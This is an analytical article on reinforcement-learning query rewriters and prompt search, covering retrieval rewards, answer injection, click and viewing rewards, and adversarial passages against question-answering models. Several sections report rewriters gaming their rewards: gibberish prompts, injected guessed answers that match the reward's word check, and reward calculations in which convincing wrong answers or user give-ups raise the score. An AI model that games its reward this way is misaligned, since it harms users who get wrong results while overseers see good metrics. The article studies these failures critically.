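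Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Training BiDAF on passages with added sentences raised its F1 under the grammatical attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and used different fake answers, F1 dropped to 39.2. This suggests that BiDAF had mainly learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

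Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, went at the question itself. Their method removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence in its answer, then repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. The importance of word $x_i$ is the drop in confidence when it goes:

$$g(x_i\mid x)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the question without that word.

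The method cut the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across SQuAD, the method shortened questions to an average of 2.27 words without changing the model's answers. People scored an F1 of 31.72 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.58 on the full ones.

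In another example, a passage says where two football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question. From then on, nobody could tell which team the question meant, yet the model kept giving the Broncos' practice ground with about 90% confidence. The model defaulted to that answer for this passage, and the question hardly affected it.

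This makes it much less surprising that ActiveQA sometimes settled on a meaningless constant question. But the method keeps only cuts that don't change the answer, so it can't show that a mangled question gets a *better* answer. It shows that the reader can give the same answer to a mangled question, so a rewriter can choose its words to raise the score in other ways.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models to be unsure about the shortened questions. Questions could then be cut to an average of 4.97 words before the SQuAD model's answer changed, up from 2.27 but still short for a question. Accuracy on normal questions didn't suffer.

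### Gibberish that carries over

The same issue arose with prompts, the instructions that accompany an input to a language model that writes text. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens (words or pieces of words) for a fixed language model. The agent wrote one prompt for a whole classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive, rather than rewriting each query.

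With 16 training examples per category, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. Many of the best prompts were gibberish. One, for switching a review between negative and positive, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

The team then restricted the agent to fluent wording, which produced prompts such as "I love my life (". The fluent prompts did much worse, with the score for preserving a review's content falling from 72.1 to 52.4.

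The gibberish also worked on models that the agent had never queried. Prompts found on small models often did as well or better on larger ones, though prompts found on large models could do badly on small ones. Strange wording therefore isn't always specific to one model, although Jia and Liang's nonsense strings lost most of their effect on a different one. Deng and colleagues think the models share some structure that these prompts activate, but did not identify it.

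They also ran into a problem with the reward. They warn that if it is simply the probability of the correct label, an agent may find a prompt that makes the model choose the same category for every input. They therefore gave a large bonus for examples the model classified correctly.

### Do current models still respond to it?

The models in these experiments are very old by 2026 standards. Newer models are far better at comprehension, but their answers still change with wording that should not matter.

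*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) suggests that some text that looks like noise has meaning. Its method searches for strings that look garbled to a person but that several language models can translate back into the original sentence. Models trained on garbled instructions performed about as well as models trained on normal ones. A string that can be turned back into the question still contains the question, so whether people can read a rewrite is a poor test of whether it has kept the meaning.

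In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A language model proposed 24 instructions about things like tone, persona or ritual, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the subject or gave advice on solving problems. The five that produced the most correct answers became the basis for 24 more, and this step happened three times. The user's question stayed the same throughout.

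With these prompts, the open model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.24% over seven benchmarks. It scored 59.79% when asked to think step by step, and 67.99% with prompts that a program had optimised for each task. The smallest model tested, with 0.8 billion parameters, did not benefit, scoring 42.74% with these prompts and 43.84% with step-by-step prompting. So sensitivity to irrelevant wording did not decrease as models grew, at least within this range. The team did not test the leading commercial models.

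Part of the gain may come from how the answers were marked. Every unrelated prompt still had to make the model answer the question directly, while the step-by-step prompt encourages long answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 83.09% with step-by-step prompting, which is low for a model of its generation. The test may have cut off long answers or failed to recognise correct ones. If so, an irrelevant prompt that kept answers short would raise the score without improving the reasoning.

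That explanation can't be complete, because the team also found unrelated prompts that pushed models towards the first option in a multiple-choice test, or towards prime numbers in arithmetic. These prompts often worked better than a direct order to do the same thing.

### Four search systems and their preferred styles

Yuan and colleagues trained current language models to rewrite queries, separately for BM25 and for three dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It can match "car" with "automobile", but which texts get close embeddings depends on its training.

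Contriever was trained on pairs of passages from the same Wikipedia article, so it is best at matching one piece of prose with another. Its rewriter learned to write short encyclopedia entries. Asked who wrote "God's Plan", it produced a paragraph about the song's release and chart success that included its own guess at the answer, Drake. The BM25 rewriter produced keywords, turning "who does dwyane wade play for right now" into "Dwyane Wade current". Qwen3-Embedding, a recent retriever trained on large numbers of matched pairs, did better with queries that still looked like questions, and people's own wording needed the least rewriting there.

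A larger rewriter, with 14 billion parameters, learned a style for Contriever that the researchers had not expected. When the query "Is it possible to be white and Latino?" was reworded as "Can someone be both white and Latino?", the NDCG@10 was 0.542. Rewording it as "Being white and Latino" gave 0.965. The short version would be an odd way to ask a person the question, but it would make a good title for an article on the subject.

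Some of the rewriters had instructions, so they did not discover all of the styles on their own. The best Contriever rewriter was told to invent a document that might answer the question. The best BM25 rewriter was told which system it was writing for and given the hint "keyword-based". A general set of instructions listed five rewriting methods without naming the system. The table gives average NDCG@10 over the eleven question sets.

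| Search system | Original query | Rewriter with general instructions | Best rewriter with tailored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.5 | 64.1 | – |

Without further training, the Contriever rewriter also raised the average score across fourteen other search collections from 28.84 to 34.98. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that was not trained on Contriever's results, lowered the average from 28.84 to 27.40, even with instructions written for Contriever. But on a collection where the task is to find duplicate questions, the trained rewriter cut the score from 83.36 to 77.27, because it writes encyclopedia-style paragraphs, which work poorly as searches for questions.

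Yuan and colleagues conclude that a style learned for one system generally doesn't transfer to another. They base this on the distance between successful queries for different systems, and did not test rewriters trained for one system on another. The distance was often above 20 in vocabulary and form but usually below 2 in meaning. They infer that the rewriters request the same information but word their queries differently for each system.

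The measurement supports the claim about dialects better than the claim about meaning. It compares the average position of all the queries written for one system with the average for another, so shuffling each system's rewrites among users would not change the result. It also never compares a rewrite with the user's original query, so two rewriters that had drifted in the same direction would look faithful. The two distances, 20 and 2, come from different formulas and can't be compared directly.

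Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When should I search more*, trained two versions of ACQO, a rewriter that can split a complex question into several queries and merge the results. They trained one version on BM25 and the other on ANCE, a dense retriever. When the researchers ran each version's queries on the other system, results dropped sharply. The BM25 version tended to write one query listing every relevant keyword, while the ANCE version tended to write several queries that read like ordinary questions or statements. Each version beat human rewrites on the system it had trained with, and some of the less readable queries did better on BM25.

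### Do larger gains mean exploitation?

BM25 and Contriever started lowest in the table and gained the most. As with BiDAF and BERT, ordinary help would produce the same pattern, so the gains don't show that the rewriters were exploiting weak systems.

A retriever's weakness doesn't fully explain how much it gains. With the same general instructions, BM25 gained 8.1 points and Contriever 9.0, but MiniLM, a small and fairly weak dense retriever, gained only 2.5. Qwen3-Embedding gained about the same as MiniLM, although it had started almost nine points higher.

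MiniLM and Qwen3-Embedding were also both trained on large sets of matched pairs, while Contriever had no such pairs and BM25 has no training at all. The gains seem to depend on how badly a person's way of asking fits the system, with much of the rewriter's work being to translate the question into wording that fits better. This is a guess based on only four systems, but it fits the table better than the idea that the rewriter exploits weak systems.

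ACQO's results support the same conclusion. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents, recall@10 rose from 88.9% to 91.6% with BM25. With ANCE, which started lower, it rose from 74.8% to 85.8%. The ANCE version gained more and wrote more natural language, so a big improvement on a weak system doesn't require strange wording.

What the reward measures also matters. NDCG@10 rewards finding a relevant document, which is just as useful if the query was oddly worded. The same can't be said of an answer that BiDAF got right by luck. Yuan and colleagues tested whether the rewrites also improved final answers on HotpotQA. When a language model read the top 20 documents, its accuracy rose from 41.4% with the original queries to 46.9% with the Contriever rewrites. For ACQO with ANCE, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 31.6%, as judged by another language model.

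How well a rewrite transfers to another system does not settle whether it is honest. Keywords suit BM25 and full sentences suit ANCE, so an honest rewrite for one can fail on the other. RLPrompt's gibberish, by contrast, transferred quite well between models. Transfer is more informative between systems that take the same kind of input, such as two dense retrievers trained on questions. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor the ACQO team reports systematically comparing the rewrites with users' original questions.

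## What if the rewriter puts its own answer in the query?

A rewriter built on a language model can often answer the question itself. If it puts that answer in the query, the search engine will find more pages that mention it. Researchers call this knowledge injection. It works well when the answer is right, but otherwise the user gets results for the rewriter's wrong guess.

For example, Yuan and colleagues' rewriter wrote an encyclopedia-style entry on "God's Plan" for Contriever. The rewriter's reasoning listed the song's writer among the details to include, and the entry opened by naming the rapper Drake. Such an entry could have suited Contriever with or without a writer's name. But the user wanted to find out who wrote the song, and the rewriter supplied a name before searching for anything.

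Invented passages like this one are popular because they score well. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) compared rewriting methods on BM25 and found that generated documents did much better than added keywords.

### "Hacking" medical search engines

The best-known study of injection by a trained rewriter is *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its full title includes the phrase "hacking real search engines", but the paper presents this as an achievement.

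The rewriter is a small language model with three billion parameters. It writes some reasoning and then a query. Part of its reward is for using the required format, and the rest depends on the search results. For medical literature, the second part rises in steps with recall in the first 3,000 results, from −3.5 points for recall below 5% to 5 points for recall of 70% or more.

Average recall on PubMed, a database of medical publications, rose from 10.36% with the original queries to 65.07%. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials, it rose from 18.01% to 63.18%. The best earlier system had reached 24.68% on PubMed and 32.11% on ClinicalTrials.gov.

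These gains need not come from injected answers. Each request describes a research topic by its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. The right result is a list of studies, so the rewriter has no short answer to put in the query. The four-part form is also a poor search query, which helps explain the low starting scores. One request was about whether the drug desmopressin reduces blood transfusions around surgery. When the researchers joined its four parts with "OR", PubMed returned none of the 27 target articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been trained on PubMed's results, wrote a compact query that combined "AND" and "OR" sensibly, and it found 20 of them.

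DeepRetrieval's query for the same request included "DDAVP", another name for the drug, and "Randomized Controlled Trial", which the request had not mentioned. The target articles came from studies cited in systematic reviews, which often accept only randomised trials. The extra condition may therefore reflect how the researchers built the test as much as what the user asked for. A user who also wanted observational studies would miss them.

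### How often did DeepRetrieval guess the answer?

Jiang and colleagues studied injection on three sets of factual questions, using BM25 to search Wikipedia. They counted a search as a hit if any of the top 20 passages contained an accepted answer.

| Question set | Hit rate, original query | Hit rate, rewrite | Gain in points | Rewrites with an injected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.0% | 72.7% | 9.7 | 22.1% |
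| TriviaQA | 76.4% | 80.6% | 4.2 | 41.5% |
| SQuAD | 71.1% | 72.9% | 1.8 | 4.6% |

Natural Questions has the largest gain but only about half as much injection as TriviaQA, so the gains don't simply follow the injection rates. To find out how much the injected answers mattered, the team removed them and searched again. Performance dropped significantly on TriviaQA, stayed fairly strong on Natural Questions and hardly changed on SQuAD.

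Jiang and colleagues describe this as adaptive behaviour, in which the rewriter learns how much to inject for each kind of question. That seems right, though incomplete. SQuAD's questions, such as "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", tend to share words with the passage that answers them, so guessing the answer adds little. Trivia questions are often more roundabout, and the answer may be the best search term.

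But the reward also makes injection unusually effective. It gives 5 points if a passage containing an accepted answer ranks in the top five, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. One TriviaQA question asks which number *The Wrath of Khan* was in the Star Trek film series, and the accepted answers are "II", "2" and "two". Read literally, the rule counts any passage containing the word "two" as a hit. A rewriter that adds the answer to a keyword search is therefore searching for the same words the reward checks for.

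Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, group this kind of training with methods whose automatically checked rewards, they write, avoid reward hacking. Such a reward involves no judge model that could be fooled, but a passage that just happens to contain the right word can still earn the same reward as one that answers the question.

To measure injection, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original query, the rewrite and the list of accepted answers. The model flagged a rewrite if part of it matched or paraphrased an accepted answer and could not be derived from the original query without prior knowledge.

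This method finds only correct guesses. If the rewriter had named the wrong songwriter, the name wouldn't have matched anything on the list, and the rewrite would have counted as free of injection. So the true share of rewrites containing a guess is probably higher than the table's figure, and the test of removing answers can't measure how much harm wrong guesses did. The paper's appendix also gives higher rates for the three sets (33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5%) without explaining the difference.

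Xu and colleagues retrained DeepRetrieval and compared it with a much simpler method that needs no reward training, in which a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a passage that might answer the question and adds it to the query. With BM25, the simpler method reached a hit rate of 80.7% on Natural Questions, against 73.2% for the retrained three-billion-parameter rewriter, and 84.1% against 79.8% on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, it scored 69.7%, which was worse than leaving the query unchanged. This pattern matches the injection study, since the model's memory helped most on the datasets where DeepRetrieval injected answers most often.

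Whether rewriting helps also depends on the search engine. When Xu and colleagues replaced BM25 with a dense retriever, the original Natural Questions queries scored 86.1%, and neither method improved on that.

### Does it help only when the model already knows?

People who generate passages for search usually call them hypothetical documents. The idea is that a passage can contain mistakes and still help, because it shares the real document's vocabulary and structure. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* that many of these passages weren't hypothetical. Language models train on Wikipedia and much of the web, so they may be reproducing the evidence the search is supposed to find.

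They tested this on three sets of fact-checking claims with seven language models. Another model checked whether each generated passage contained a sentence that followed from the reference evidence. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of passages did, depending on the claims, the model and the method.

On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia facts, BM25 found 31.0% of the evidence in its top five results when it searched for the claim itself. With passages generated by GPT-4o-mini, it found 40.5% of the evidence for claims whose passage matched the evidence and 23.8% for the rest. Yoon and colleagues conclude that generated passages helped consistently only when they matched the evidence.

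The comparison has a weakness, because the 31.0% is an average over all the claims, while the 23.8% covers only those where the model failed to produce matching text. Those claims may be more obscure and harder to search for however the query is worded. Showing that the generated passages did harm would require a baseline for the same claims. Yoon and colleagues say that their results don't prove the models memorised the evidence, and may not extend beyond fact-checking.

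Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) made the fairer comparison in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They first asked a language model each question directly, then sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly, with a separate baseline for each group. The table shows how NDCG@10 (out of 100) changed when Llama 3 8B wrote a passage answering the question, and when a rewriter trained to paraphrase reworded the question instead.

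| Questions and search system | Answer passage, model doesn't know | Answer passage, model knows | Paraphrase, model doesn't know | Paraphrase, model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | +7.42 | +9.44 | +3.77 | +3.80 |
| TriviaQA, BM25 | +3.18 | +3.93 | +1.63 | +1.66 |
| MS MARCO web queries, BM25 | −1.13 | +4.00 | +0.01 | +1.79 |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | −2.34 | +2.52 | +0.55 | +2.16 |
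| MS MARCO web queries, Contriever | −14.10 | −8.24 | −7.13 | −3.39 |

Injection can therefore help even when the model doesn't appear to know the answer. With BM25, answer passages improved results on Natural Questions and TriviaQA even for questions the model got wrong. A wrong passage still adds related words. The split between known and unknown questions is also imperfect. On these two datasets, the model's reply had to match the reference answer exactly, so it could probably answer some of the "unknown" questions in other words. Even so, whether the model knew the answer usually affected the results, and on MS MARCO with BM25 it determined whether the passages helped or hurt.

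Abe and colleagues trace much of the harm to wrong names. Search engines give names a lot of weight, and an answer to a "who" or "what" question usually contains one. When the model lacked the knowledge, answer passages did not improve search results for these questions on MS MARCO with BM25, but they still improved results for "how" questions. The paraphrasing rewriter never fell below the baseline on either type, probably because rewording a question doesn't require knowing the answer.

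### An invented example

A reward that averages over users can favour guessing even when guessing badly hurts some of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rewriter's guesses are right 70% of the time. The search succeeds 90% of the time after a right guess and 20% of the time after a wrong one. With no guess, it succeeds 60% of the time, whether or not a guess would have been right.

| Group, out of 100 users | Successful searches without a guess | Successful searches with a guess |
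|---|---|---|
| 70 users whose question the rewriter guesses correctly | 42 | 63 |
| 30 users whose question it guesses wrongly | 18 | 6 |
| All 100 | 60 | 69 |

Guessing wins by nine points, so training would favour it. But 30 of the 100 users see their chance of success fall from 60% to 20%. If $p$ is the share of guesses that are right, guessing pays whenever

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.6,$$

which means whenever $p$ is above about 57%.

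Every query from this rewriter contains a guess, but the DeepRetrieval study's method would give an injection rate of 70% because it counts only correct guesses. Removing those guesses would lower the users' success from 90% to 60%, so injection would look purely helpful. The analysis would leave out the 30 users harmed by wrong guesses.

The same reward also favours selective guessing. If the rewriter left the query unchanged whenever its guess was wrong, 81 searches would succeed instead of 69. The harm from injection therefore depends on how well the rewriter can identify its wrong guesses. No real rewriter can do this perfectly, and the reward would still favour guessing when the guess has a 60% chance of being right.

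A guess will probably also fail some users more than others. It will tend to fail someone looking for a little-known person with a famous namesake, for example. Abe and colleagues tested queries containing a name shared by at least four different people or things. Adding generated text generally helped or did no harm when the user wanted a very popular meaning, as measured by Wikipedia page views, but the benefit shrank for rarer meanings.

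### Evidence that comes from the guess

When the rewriter puts a guess in the query, the search results tend to mention it. If the guess is "Drake", the answering model may read ten passages about Drake and treat them as ten independent reasons to give that answer, even though the search returned them partly because the query included that name. The user may then see an answer with several supporting links.

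Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much support is lost:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{right})}{P(E\mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here $E$ is a top result that mentions both Drake and the song. Suppose again that a guess has a 70% chance of being right. If the query doesn't name Drake, this result might turn up 80% of the time when the guess is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so seeing it raises the probability to about 95%. If the query does name Drake, the same result might turn up 95% of the time when he wrote the song and 80% of the time when he only performed it, so seeing it raises the probability to just 73%. These numbers are also invented. An answering model that isn't shown how the query was worded could easily give the guess far too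 high a probability.

A page that lists the song's writing credits is good evidence however the system found it. The problems are pages that only mention the name and pages about other candidates that the search never returned.

Current search agents vary widely in how they handle a wrong starting guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that models couldn't answer from memory. They gave each agent a question and let it search or open documents up to eight times in total. In some runs, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

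The wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of two GPT-5.6 models by 42 and 43.5 percentage points, and their searches became much less likely to return any document supporting the right answer. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost about 21 points each, although their searches returned such documents about as often as before. A bad guess can therefore misdirect the search, or lead a model to the wrong answer even when the search finds evidence for the right one. Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) lost no accuracy.

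In these tests, the user stated the guess openly. A rewriter's guess may be harder to correct, because the answering model may receive only the results, with no indication that the query contained a guess.

### Testing a guess or confirming it

A good defence of injection is that experts also search for the answer they suspect, since this is often the quickest way to check it. A doctor who suspects a rare disease will search for it by name, because a general search on the symptoms could return thousands of pages.

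A search that includes a guess should be able to show if the guess is wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a classic task that illustrates this, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses it as a starting point for studying how language models choose evidence. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and try other sets of three to work out what it is. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that they fit. This settles little, because they would also fit the real rule, which is any three rising numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers fit the real rule but not the suspected one.

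Searching for "God's Plan written by Drake" is like trying 8, 10, 12. Searching for the song's writing credits could bring up other names. A system can reasonably run both searches, provided it treats Drake as a guess and drops his name if the credits don't list him.

Repeated searches for one candidate answer don't show whether an agent is checking that answer or only trying to confirm it. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) counts an agent as showing confirmation bias if it spends half or more of its searches and other tool calls on the same wrong answer. The model that makes this judgement is given the correct answer. An agent carefully checking a correct answer could produce much the same list of searches.

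Yuan and colleagues give an example of a rewriter catching its own assumption. The question was which month a Rolling Stones album featuring the musician Jim Price came out. After the first search, the rewriter wrote in its reasoning that its earlier query might have assumed a May release, which the sources hadn't confirmed. Its second query named three albums from the search results and didn't assume a month.

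Looking at more opposing evidence may not be enough. Xiao and Yu also told agents to seek counter-evidence or read both sides, and found that the agents could open more of the opposing documents and still become less accurate.

A trained rewriter can also score well without committing to an answer. Jiang and colleagues asked DeepRetrieval to find documents that would support or refute the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed". GPT-4o's query added eight other ways of saying "unemployed" and returned pages about job hunting. DeepRetrieval's query included both "employed" and "unemployed", and the page about Dennis, a British businessman, ranked first. The most likely reason for that ranking, though, is that the query also repeated his name four times.

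## What if the reward is a click or an AI judge's score?

Word overlap and recall only work when someone has already written down the right answer or marked the right documents. A video platform has no such answers or labels for the millions of searches its users type each day. Some designers therefore reward a rewriter for what people do after a search, such as watching a video or not searching again. Others use a second AI model to grade the rewriter's work.

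### Crepe cake

WeFair, the rewriter for WeChat's short-video search, receives the user's query together with recent searches and viewing history. Ren and colleagues illustrate the risk with a user who types "crepe cake" just after searching for videos of people eating cake. The same user watched some recipe tutorials longer ago.

| Rewrite | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| crepe cake eating videos | Faithful | It fits the recent searches |
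| how to make crepe cake | Intent drift | The old history supports it, but the user doesn't want a recipe now |
| dairy-free crepe cake recipe | Hallucination | Nothing in the query or history mentions dairy |
| crepe cake (unchanged) | Missed rewrite | It adds no error, but the query stays ambiguous |

Intent drift here means a change that the user's history supports but that doesn't match what they want now. Hallucination means adding something that neither the query nor the history supports. The dairy-free recipe also changes the task, but the team counts it only as hallucination, so the two rates don't overlap.

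Drift is harder to catch, because the recipe would pass a check against the user's history. The user might even watch a recipe video to the end, and the rewrite would then score well under a reward based on viewing time.

Ren and colleagues train WeFair in three stages. In the first, called demonstration, the model learns from 1.5 million records of what people searched for and what they had been doing beforehand. It then learns from cases in which someone typed a query, clicked nothing, typed another query and watched a result for more than ten seconds. Other examples train it to leave a query unchanged.

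The second stage, preference training, uses data on which videos users watched. The model writes 64 candidate rewrites for each query. A candidate counts as good if its top ten results include a relevant video that the user went on to watch, and bad if its top 100 include none. The user's own rewording also serves as a good example. Training then makes the good candidates more likely relative to the bad ones.

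The last stage, verification, uses GRPO with a strict reward. A rewrite gets 2 points if it exactly matches what the user typed next, and correctly leaving a query alone gets 0.5. Everything else gets 0, including a perfect paraphrase of what the user typed next.

The test set had 12,528 queries that needed a rewrite and 7,168 that didn't. The table compares WeFair with three other rewriters. WeWrite is the platform's previous rewriter, which Cheng, Wang and colleagues described in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search* (2026). Ren and colleagues adapted AWHCP, a rewriter from online shopping, to WeChat. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a commercial model with no special training for the task. "2B" means two billion parameters.

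| Rewriter | Intent drift | Hallucination | Rewrote when needed | Left alone when appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeFair-2B | 5.36% | 2.43% | 94.51% | 53.35% |
| WeWrite-2B | 16.45% | 6.39% | 95.79% | 10.04% |
| AWHCP-2B | 14.88% | 7.28% | 97.32% | 4.46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.16% | 0.78% | 76.50% | 54.02% |

WeFair drifted about a third as often as WeWrite. Gemini drifted even less often, but it also rewrote fewer of the queries that needed rewriting. When they did rewrite those queries, Gemini drifted 5.4% of the time and WeFair 5.7%.

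An AI model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labeled the rewrites for drift, based partly on what each user did next. Its labels matched human reviewers' labels on 96.6% of 500 rewrites, but all 500 were Gemini's, so its accuracy on WeFair's rewrites is less certain.

In a ten-day online test against WeWrite, WeFair in relative terms raised the click-through rate by 2.951%, raised the rate of views longer than ten seconds by 2.593%, and reduced repeat searches by 2.350%. Part of the gain came from a retrieval method that the team added at the same time. Without it, the click-through rate rose by 1.954%, the rate of longer views rose by 2.281%, and repeat searches fell by 1.628%.

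These figures can't show that drift fell, because WeWrite did well on similar measures while drifting on about one in six queries. In its own online test, it raised the number of long views by 1.07% and cut repeat searches by 2.97%.

Drift can hide the result a user wants, as one of WeFair's own failures shows. A user who had been looking for a particular city's education bureau typed "education account". WeFair changed this to "Education Bureau video account", omitting the city. The account the user probably wanted held the top two places under the comparison system, but was missing from the first six results with WeFair's rewrite.

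### Did viewing feedback cause the drift?

Ren and colleagues blame drift on training that puts too much weight on what people watch. That is plausible, but WeWrite's drift is poor evidence for it, because WeWrite's reward did not include viewing time. Cheng and colleagues used viewing time only to select training examples, keeping pairs in which the user spent less than 2.4 seconds on the first query's results and more than ten on the second's. The reward itself was

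$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha\,\text{clip}(\log(v+1)) & \text{if } S > \tau \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the word overlap between the rewrite and the user's next query, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $v$ is how often people have searched for that exact rewrite before. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the popularity bonus, and "clip" keeps it within limits. The bonus favours queries that the platform is likely to have results for.

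The bonus could also favour rewrites that drift from what the user wants. Suppose a user searches for "crepe cake eating videos" and the agent rewrites this as "how to make crepe cake". The two queries share two words in the same order, which gives an overlap of about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.4, the rewrite would pass, and if more people search for recipes than for eating videos, it would get a higher reward than the user's own words. However, Cheng and colleagues don't give the real threshold, and their results suggest the opposite effect. Adding the bonus raised the share of rewrites close to the user's next query from 56.4% to 58.3%.

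AWHCP drifted nearly as often as WeWrite, although its reward combined writing quality, format and keyword-search results and used no viewing data. Drift therefore doesn't require a viewing reward.

Ren and colleagues also retrained the two-billion-parameter WeFair with different combinations of stages and rewards, which is a fairer test of viewing feedback.

| Training after the examples | Faithful rewrites when needed | Left alone when appropriate | Overall accuracy |
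|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.67% | 25.45% | 55.48% |
| Viewing preferences | 75.86% | 22.78% | 56.54% |
| Exact-match reward | 78.93% | 55.37% | 70.35% |
| Viewing preferences, then exact-match reward | 83.95% | 53.35% | 72.81% |
| Exact-match reward plus viewing reward | 63.47% | 15.85% | 46.14% |
| Exact-match reward plus similarity reward | 65.39% | 13.81% | 46.62% |
| Exact-match reward plus judge-model reward | 68.20% | 14.24% | 48.56% |

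Viewing data helped when the team used it in the middle stage of training. As an extra reward in the last stage it did a lot of harm, but so did word similarity and a judge model's approval. All three left the rewriter less accurate than before any reinforcement learning. The team didn't report drift separately for any of these comparisons, so it's unclear which part of the training reduced it.

The way the points added up may have caused the harm. Suppose the rewriter estimates a probability $p$ that a query needs rewriting. With the exact-match reward alone, the trained rewriter matched the user's words on about 23% of the queries that needed a rewrite. Rewriting therefore earns about $2 \times 0.23p = 0.46p$ on average, and leaving the query alone earns $0.5(1-p)$. Rewriting earns more on average when $p$ is above 0.52.

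About another 56% of its rewrites were faithful but not exact. If each of those earned an extra 0.5, rewriting would earn about $0.74p$ and would be worthwhile whenever $p$ was above 0.40. The rewriter would then start changing queries it should leave alone, as happened in the last three rows. This is a rough calculation, but it would explain why three very different rewards did similar damage.

### When giving up looks like success

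Another common signal is whether the user asks again. *Reinforcement Learning from Reformulations in Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Kaiser, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2021) presents CONQUER, a system that learns from this signal. It gets −1 if the user's next question rephrases the last one and +1 if the user moves on to something new. CONQUER uses this reward to train the program that finds the answers. It has no rewriter, but the same reward could train one.

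In their example, someone who has been asking about *Avengers: Endgame* asks "What was the next from Marvel?" and gets the answer "Stan Lee". The user can see this is wrong because Stan Lee is a person, not a film, so they rephrase. But if the answer had been *Captain Marvel*, which came out before *Endgame*, the user might have believed it and moved on, in which case the wrong answer would have received a reward of +1.

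Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, and $g$ the share of wrong answers after which the user moves on anyway. If users always move on after a right answer, the average reward is

$$a + (1-a)(2g-1).$$

A rewriter could increase this by raising $a$ or $g$. Suppose one rewriter gets the right answer half the time, and its mistakes are obvious, so only 20% of them go unchallenged. Its average reward is 0.2. A second rewriter is right only 40% of the time, but users move on after 70% of its mistakes, because the answers look convincing or because they have lost patience. Its average reward is 0.64, so training would favour it even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

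CONQUER coped well with users who gave up. It eventually answered 33.9% of questions correctly when simulated users always rephrased after a wrong answer, and 35.3% when they sometimes moved on instead. This is probably because the average reward still rises with accuracy $a$ if $g$, the chance that a user gives up after a wrong answer, is the same whatever the system does. The average reward is then $2(1-g)a + 2g - 1$. Giving up therefore distorts training only if the agent can influence how often it happens.

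CONQUER had little chance to do that in the test. The simulated users gave up only after running through all the recorded rephrasings, of which there were up to four. The researchers collected these from 30 students, whom they prompted to rephrase whenever an answer was wrong. In real use, people have to notice the mistake themselves.

In Microsoft's search data, the absence of a click reveals little about whether a search succeeded. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges to review recordings of complete search sessions. Of 1,895 searches without a click, 46.8% had failed, while in the rest the user had found what they needed on the results page. Among searches with a click, 6.5% had failed. The sample overrepresented difficult sessions, so these aren't typical failure rates.

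Rephrasing is ambiguous too. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a creative assistant whose users rephrased more often in chat (44.4%) than when browsing a gallery of results (33.1%). Rephrasing in the gallery meant the results were irrelevant, but in chat people mostly wanted to adjust what the assistant had made, with requests like "make it bluer". CONQUER's rule could count many of those requests as failures.

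### A rewriter that learned to hedge

Clicks are more direct evidence than silence, but they depend on more than quality. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the follow-up questions that a ByteDance chatbot suggests to its users. People clicked the first suggestion more often because of its position, so the team trained its reward model only on cases where someone had skipped the first suggestion. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), training on raw clicks lowered the overall click rate.

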